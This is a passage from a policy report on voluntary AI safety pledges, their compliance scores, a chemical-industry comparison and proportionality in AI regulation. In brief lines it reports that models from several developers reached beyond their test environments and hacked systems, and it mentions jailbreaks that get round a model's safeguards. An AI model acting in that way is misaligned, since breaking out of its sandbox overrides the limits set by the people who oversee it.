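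The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for companies that joined later, instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. That brings in companies behind the frontier, but new qualifiers weaken the duties. For example, testers need to examine the listed dangers only where relevant to the model, and information sharing has to be consistent with a company's contracts.

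The commitments took effect immediately, but the companies set no deadlines for carrying them out. They gave no outside body the right to check compliance and agreed to no penalty for breaking them. They intended the pledge to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not say who would decide when that had happened. A company could now argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has released it from the pledge. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the commitments on the company's website, which at least makes them a public statement that a consumer-protection authority could hold against OpenAI.

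### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. By February 2025 the number of signatories had reached twenty, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have signed.

The pledge repeats several promises from 2023, including red-teaming, information sharing and the protection of unreleased weights. Its main addition, recorded in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, is that companies without a published safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025, when anyone could check whether a company had a framework on its website.

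The signatories also agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, during training. They would define thresholds above which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model that exceeds one if safeguards cannot bring the risk back below it. Even with that condition, this is the only one of the three pledges that commits companies to holding a model back. The summary by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, omits the condition.

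How much that promise restricts a company depends on where the company sets its thresholds. A company could keep the promise by defining "intolerable" so strictly that no foreseeable model would qualify, or by judging its own safeguards adequate. The signatories agreed to seek input on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

The companies promised to assign internal responsibility for the work and to be open about how they carry it out. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit of publishing it. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in their risk assessments, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

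### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after President Trump's preferred term for AI and is fewer than 400 words long. Trump signed it with six executives: chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk for xAI.

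Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, adds that the conversation was with House Speaker Mike Johnson, and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Huang helped gather support. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but Politico, to which Meta declined to comment, confirmed them with five people familiar with the meeting.

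Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges, so they do not object to voluntary commitments in general. Microsoft's absence matters because the company develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The accord has four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

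1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
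4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The clause on hacking is the easiest for outsiders to check, because the victim of a break-in may report it. The clause followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The other duties concern procedures, and the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the company decides how strong they should be. Board oversight is also a weaker check where one shareholder controls the votes that elect the directors, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

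The accord does not require companies to publish anything, and it sets no level of risk at which a company would hold back a model. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which was a stronger signal of caution than its signature. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the agreed measures in some form, or had promised them before.

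Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. This is weaker than the 2023 text, in which the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

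### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to oversee it. At its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on risks from AI and asked one of its members, Emil Michael, to create ways for companies to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

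On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording for the last commitment, that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

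These dates make the accord much easier to test than it was in September. By early January, anyone should be able to see which companies have announced a roadmap. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice and face no clear penalty for missing a date. The companies are to monitor "critical areas", which are not defined beyond the examples in the accord.

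The published terms also do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how much access the auditor gets, or whether anyone outside will see the findings. Anthropic's arrangement with METR might satisfy the requirement, but so might a much shallower review by a consultancy.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Companies may sensibly want an auditor's advice when writing those standards, but an auditor who helped write a standard is less independent when judging whether it is good enough.

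### The three pledges compared

| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, then 8 more | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Most testable act | Publish a report on each significant new model | Publish a safety framework | Hire an external auditor |
| Deadline | None | The French summit, February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added after signing |
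| Public evidence | Model reports | Frameworks | Roadmap only |
| Outside check | Outside red-teamers, on the company's terms | Optional | Auditor whom the company hires |
| Condition for holding back a model | None | Risk above the company's own threshold, despite safeguards | None |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |
| Relation to law | Lapses when equivalent rules take effect | No expiry linked to new law | Companies accept that codifying it may make sense |

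The accord is the only one of the three pledges that makes outside checks of a company's controls a standard requirement, but it requires companies to publish less than either earlier pledge. If the auditors' reports stay private, the public will have to trust the companies' boards to act on them.

### Testing by government before release

Governments also test models themselves under separate voluntary arrangements. At the 2023 summit in Britain, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but three had not yet given access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

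The June 2026 US executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The assessments focus on models that are good at hacking, and national security agencies can take part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Formally, a company can decline to take part, or it can take part and release its model regardless of what the testers find.

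In practice, companies have had less freedom. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported in the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received a nod from the government before widely releasing their most powerful models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the negotiations over its GPT-5.6 model "a very productive process". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

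Anthropic's experience shows why a company might not feel free to refuse. Amazon had flagged a way to get round the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the government eventually responded with the June export controls. Officials and companies had no agreed scale for judging when such a weakness is serious enough to justify action. One source told Axios that such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

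This form of testing has an advantage over the three pledges because officials can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's account. It also puts pressure on companies, but that pressure is unpredictable because it comes from powers that the order does not mention. A company cannot know in advance which result will lead to trouble, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

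Secrecy makes this worse. The order required a detailed voluntary framework by 1 August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were still urging the White House to publish it.

The government may also lack the staff to test models well. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI plan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that officials had "sidelined" CAISI and that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. With so few experts, the government may do little more in a 30-day review than check the company's own tests.

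### The case for voluntary pledges

The most practical argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The 2023 signatories accepted theirs at once, while Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported that pledge, partly because it showed that companies could accept more oversight and remain competitive. But companies can still be slow to act after they sign. The 2026 accord had no dates for its first nine weeks, and its audits still have no completion date.

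A pledge is also easier to adapt than a statute. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety methods. For example, the companies agreed to the accord's clause on hacking within weeks of several disclosures, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

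Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia argues that the companies' intentions have to match the public interest, and that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Flexibility is most useful when a company uses it to improve its safeguards, but a voluntary pledge also lets the company relax them. A law such as SB 53 can keep some of that flexibility while requiring developers to follow the frameworks they write.

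The best evidence that voluntary pledges are useful is that some have served as trials for later laws. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the 2023 commitments as a "bridge to government action." The Biden administration followed them with an order that required companies to share safety test results with the government, although Trump later scrapped that requirement. Sixteen months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California made doing so a legal requirement. By then, legislators could see that companies were able to do it.

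However, such a trial covers only what companies were willing to promise. California's law sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve. Lawmakers who want stricter rules get little help from a pledge that didn't include them.

### The case against

Rugaber and colleagues report criticism that the accord's pledges are too vague. They also report the view of Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Zuckerberg answered the criticism by calling the accord "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". The December dates partly support this, since they made a broad text more specific. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so even a vague accord did not bring in the whole industry.

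The accord's lack of a penalty is harder to defend. In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added that an audit, the accord's most powerful tool, would not stop incidents like the summer's break-ins. Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

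Barbry also said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when calls for regulation are growing, because a company that breaks its word gives lawmakers a reason to act. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials have already shown with export controls that they can hurt a company without a new law. Still, such pressure is a poor substitute for a penalty tied to the promise, because officials could use it against a company that kept its word or spare one that broke it.

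The most serious objection to voluntary pledges is that they displace law. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that the White House commitments might either become a building block for regulation or block it. The objection applies with more force to the 2026 accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day he signed it, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails". Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models, but the United States had not joined them.

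Defenders of the accord can point to its sentence on codifying its steps, and to what Congress has done since. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, on the same day that the companies agreed to their deadlines. The accord has not stopped lawmakers from proposing strict rules. It may still reduce support for those bills if members of Congress come to see the audits as sufficient, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured such an effect. Congress had also failed to pass a comprehensive AI safety law in the years before the accord.

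## Whether the voluntary promises were kept

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 gave an outside body the right to check compliance, so researchers have had to rely mostly on what the companies publish. The accord of September 2026 is too new to judge because its first deadline is 31 December.

### The White House commitments, scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used the pledge's wording to turn its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model-weight security, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need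 it.

A company earned a mark only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, system cards, technical reports and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, journalism, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

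Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement. If two people using the same rubric disagree on about a quarter of the cases, a company can often find a reading under which it has complied.

The average score was 52%.

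| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

These totals come from adding up the paper's scores for each commitment. One sentence in the paper gives higher figures, 83% for Anthropic and Microsoft and 80% for Google, but only the lower totals match the reported average.

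The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed that September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but companies got all four marks by default if their flagship models produced neither. Scale AI got four of its eleven marks this way. The seven companies whose models do produce audio or images still averaged 84%.

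The lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, and none met all three indicators. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two. Palantir is among the eleven zeros in the paper's summary, but in the appendix it gets full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models. Using the appendix's marks would raise the average to 23%.

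### How OpenAI reached 83%

| Commitment | OpenAI's marks | Indicators not met |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | None |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | None |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | Programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 of 2 | None |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | None |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
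| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 (83%) | |

Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects the total more than rewards for outsiders, which has two. If each commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85% and the average company 48%.

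A more lenient scorer might have decided several of these marks differently. For example, the researchers gave OpenAI no mark for helping citizens understand AI, although it had set up a $2 million fund for AI education with Microsoft. They reasoned that the fund was meant to explain what AI can do, not its nature or limitations.

OpenAI's mark for including AI systems in its bug bounty may be too generous. The researchers cite a 2023 OpenAI announcement as evidence that the bounty covers problems with its models. But in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded such problems. Without that mark, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic at 80%.

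A yes-or-no indicator also doesn't show whether the work was thorough or rushed. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, although Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. Stein-Perlman judged overall that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, ran bounties that left out jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

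### Silence and inaction

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. The companies promised to carry out eight sets of activities, but only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. They may also have good reasons for keeping quiet, since a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. OpenAI, for example, received no mark for insider threats. The entry reads "No evidence found" but cites a 2024 article headlined *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*, so OpenAI may well have had a programme that it had not described.

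Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises in private. They respond that the commitments were public and prominent, that the companies say they support transparency, and that each company can raise its score by publishing more. They add that every indicator on the security of model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security. They want future pledges to require each company to report what it has done, for example six months after signing.

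This is a good argument for holding companies responsible for their silence, but the scores still do not measure compliance. An average of 17% is very weak evidence of how well companies protect their weights.

Public reporting is the exception, because a company that promised to report and published nothing has broken its promise. This makes it the best test of compliance in the study, at least for companies whose models were powerful enough for the pledge to cover. By the end of 2024, Anthropic had met all seven indicators for public reporting, Google and Amazon had met six, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had met five.

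The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show what companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

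### The Seoul deadline

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, is easier to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks that September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty signatories, including all six companies most important to this report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most nine of the twelve.

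The other eight had not done what they promised. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test and got a worse result. It reported on 19 February that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met the pledge in full. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something, in xAI's case only a draft.

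xAI's handling of its draft framework is some of the clearest evidence that a company can publish a framework without being bound by it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. In August the company published its final framework without the thresholds. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

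The same study, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of how complete the twelve frameworks are. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second, at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None of the twelve committed to a process for finding previously unidentified kinds of danger.

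The scoring criteria describe what mature industries such as aviation do, which is well beyond what the Seoul pledge required, so these scores do not mean that companies broke four-fifths of their promises. But an unrealistic standard cannot fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

There are also reasons to treat the ranking with caution. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers scored only the documents, so a company with careful staff but a thin framework would score badly. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before February 2026, when the company made its central commitment conditional.

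### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the latest edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies, not including Microsoft, until 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and came from public material, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

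| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

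The Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- overall, and failed DeepSeek and Mistral. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+.

The grades are a broad expert opinion that covers both broken promises and conduct the companies never promised to avoid. For example, the reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers, including Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode, campaign for stricter rules.

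The index is more useful for its findings on particular promises. About 16 months after the deadline, the institute was still telling Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which had both signed the Seoul commitments, to publish a full safety framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

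Companies can weaken their pledges without breaking them, because the Seoul commitments let them set and revise their own thresholds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, overstated what the policies allow when he said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI, for instance, may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. But Russell is right that the policies are getting weaker, and a promise that a company relaxes before it becomes hard to keep offers little protection, even if the company never breaks it.

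### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

No one has yet measured whether voluntary AI commitments reduce harm, but researchers have done so for other industries. One of the best-studied cases is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

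The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed practices without setting performance targets, so a member had to work on reducing its waste continually, for example, but could choose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to verify it, and by the time of the first major study the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

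That study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), tested whether members became cleaner. The test was possible because a federal law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant had reported.

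Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members, compared with about 2 for members.

The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. Over the decade the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the programme may have contributed by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

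King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A poor performer could join to look respectable (adverse selection) and then make little effort because nobody was checking (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) drew on this and later studies of the programme and added free riding, where a company enjoys the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it.

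By 2002 the industry had tightened Responsible Care by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. He also concluded that effective programmes tend to have both pressure from government or campaigners and impartial checks on compliance.

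### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI companies' voluntary pledges have similar motives to the codes that trade associations impose on their members, and much the same design. Jennifer Nash, who has studied these codes, found that they emerge in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. AI companies have mostly promised to carry out procedures and publish documents. They set their own thresholds, and nobody has expelled a signatory for missing a deadline.

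The AI pledges have the advantage of covering few companies. Only six have signed the 2026 accord, and journalists and researchers watch all six closely, whereas about 160 chemical companies belonged to Responsible Care by 1996. King and Lenox thought that small numbers had helped a similar programme in nuclear power to succeed, but a regulator also backed that programme. The nuclear association twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI companies also face a government that can hurt them, as US officials have already used export controls against Anthropic, but it does not enforce the pledges.

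It is unclear whether AI pledges attract the worst performers, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did. The first companies to sign the White House commitments disclosed the most, which might suggest that the pledges attract better performers. But companies that disclose more are not necessarily safer, and the early signatories also build the most capable models, which may be the most dangerous.

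The biggest difference is in the data. Wang and colleagues could establish which companies had published evidence of following the White House commitments, which is like checking whether a chemical company had adopted the codes. King and Lenox could also test whether pollution fell, because since before the programme began, the law had required members and non-members to report their pollution in the same units. AI has no such record. The nearest equivalent is the incident reports California now requires, but these cover only serious events at large developers and began long after the companies made their first promises.

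## What companies mean by proportionate regulation

AI companies often say they would accept proportionate regulation. This could mean that a rule's burden should match the size of the risk or the size of the company. The two are different because a small company can build a dangerous model.

Courts in the EU and elsewhere use proportionality as a legal test with three parts. A rule must be suitable, meaning it can achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome rule would work equally well. It must also strike a fair balance, meaning its benefits justify its burden, even if no milder rule would work. Suppose a government wants to stop thieves from copying model weights. A duty to post a warning online would be unsuitable because it would not stop them. A ban on connecting the computers that store the weights to any network would be unnecessary if encryption and access limits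 protected the weights equally well. Requiring a university laboratory to guard a weak model around the clock would fail the balance test because theft of that model would do too little harm to justify the burden.

US courts have no general proportionality test for regulation. For state laws, the closest equivalent is the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in Pike v. Bruce Church, which lets courts strike down a law whose burden on trade between states clearly exceeds its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, used this argument against California's SB 1047 and called the bill's benefits to the state "essentially nil". The governor vetoed the bill, so no court considered the argument. In American debates, proportionality is mostly a political argument, and companies can emphasize whichever part of it suits them.

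### Four meanings

Some companies mean that the law should exempt small developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that the company had tried to limit collateral damage by "exempting smaller companies unlikely to produce frontier models from the law" (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). Meta focuses instead on small firms that build on open models such as its own. It complained that SB 1047 "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Exempting small developers would not fully address this complaint, because rules on Meta could still affect which models those firms can download.

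Others want rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the models. OpenAI (2024) told California that states could write "targeted AI policies to address issues like potential bias in hiring, deepfakes", but wanted the federal government to write the rules on frontier models. Google went further over the EU's AI Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute, argued that duties should fall lower down the value chain. Colorado's AI law regulates by use, and Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted its focus on the business sector or application with SB 1047's focus on the model. A law based on use can impose heavy duties when a bank uses a model to judge loan applications and almost none when a novelist uses the same model to edit a chapter.

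A third meaning is that duties should rise with risk, regardless of the developer's size. Anthropic (2024) described companies' safety frameworks as policies that require "heightened safety and security measures when risk thresholds are met". The EU's AI Act is also tiered by risk, from outright prohibitions to light transparency duties.

Finally, companies use "proportionate" for rules that require disclosure but do not prescribe safety measures. In the same letter, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan, but said that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". It argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked best. AEI makes a similar case for the current state laws, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

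These meanings can conflict. A start-up with a very dangerous model would be exempt from a rule that excludes small developers but would face the heaviest duties under a rule based on risk.

### Compute, cost and revenue thresholds

A compute threshold is useful because a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and because the amount of computation is a rough guide to a model's abilities. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide over time.

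A cost threshold is meant to spare developers with small budgets. SB 1047 measured the cost of training compute at average cloud market prices when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), trade groups objected that tying the threshold to market prices made it uncertain which models the bill covered. This uncertainty would mainly have affected models near the threshold.

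A revenue threshold is the easiest to check because companies already keep accounts, but revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

SB 1047 set thresholds for both compute and cost, at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test, which determines only which developers have the heavier duties. The $500 million revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

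Andreessen Horowitz argued in August 2024 that SB 1047's thresholds would soon apply to start-ups, because the computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It was right that a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, but wrong that at least three models already exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold. It counted all the computation used to train models such as Llama 3.1 from scratch, whereas the threshold counted only the computation used to alter a model the bill already covered. The firm also pointed to start-ups that had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's $100 million figure was for the cost of training a single model.

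### Four developers under two bills

The table applies the statutory figures to four imaginary developers.

| Developer | Training | Revenue last year | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 10²⁴ operations, $1 million | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $150 million | $20 million | Fully covered | Covered, with lighter duties |
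| Large frontier company | 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $400 million | $10 billion | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Firm adapting an open model | 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning, $1 million | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither bill covers the university, because its model is too small. SB 1047 would have covered a private university that trained a model as large as the start-up's, but not a state university, because the bill applied only to nongovernmental bodies. SB 53 has no exemption for academic research, but New York's RAISE Act does, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out.

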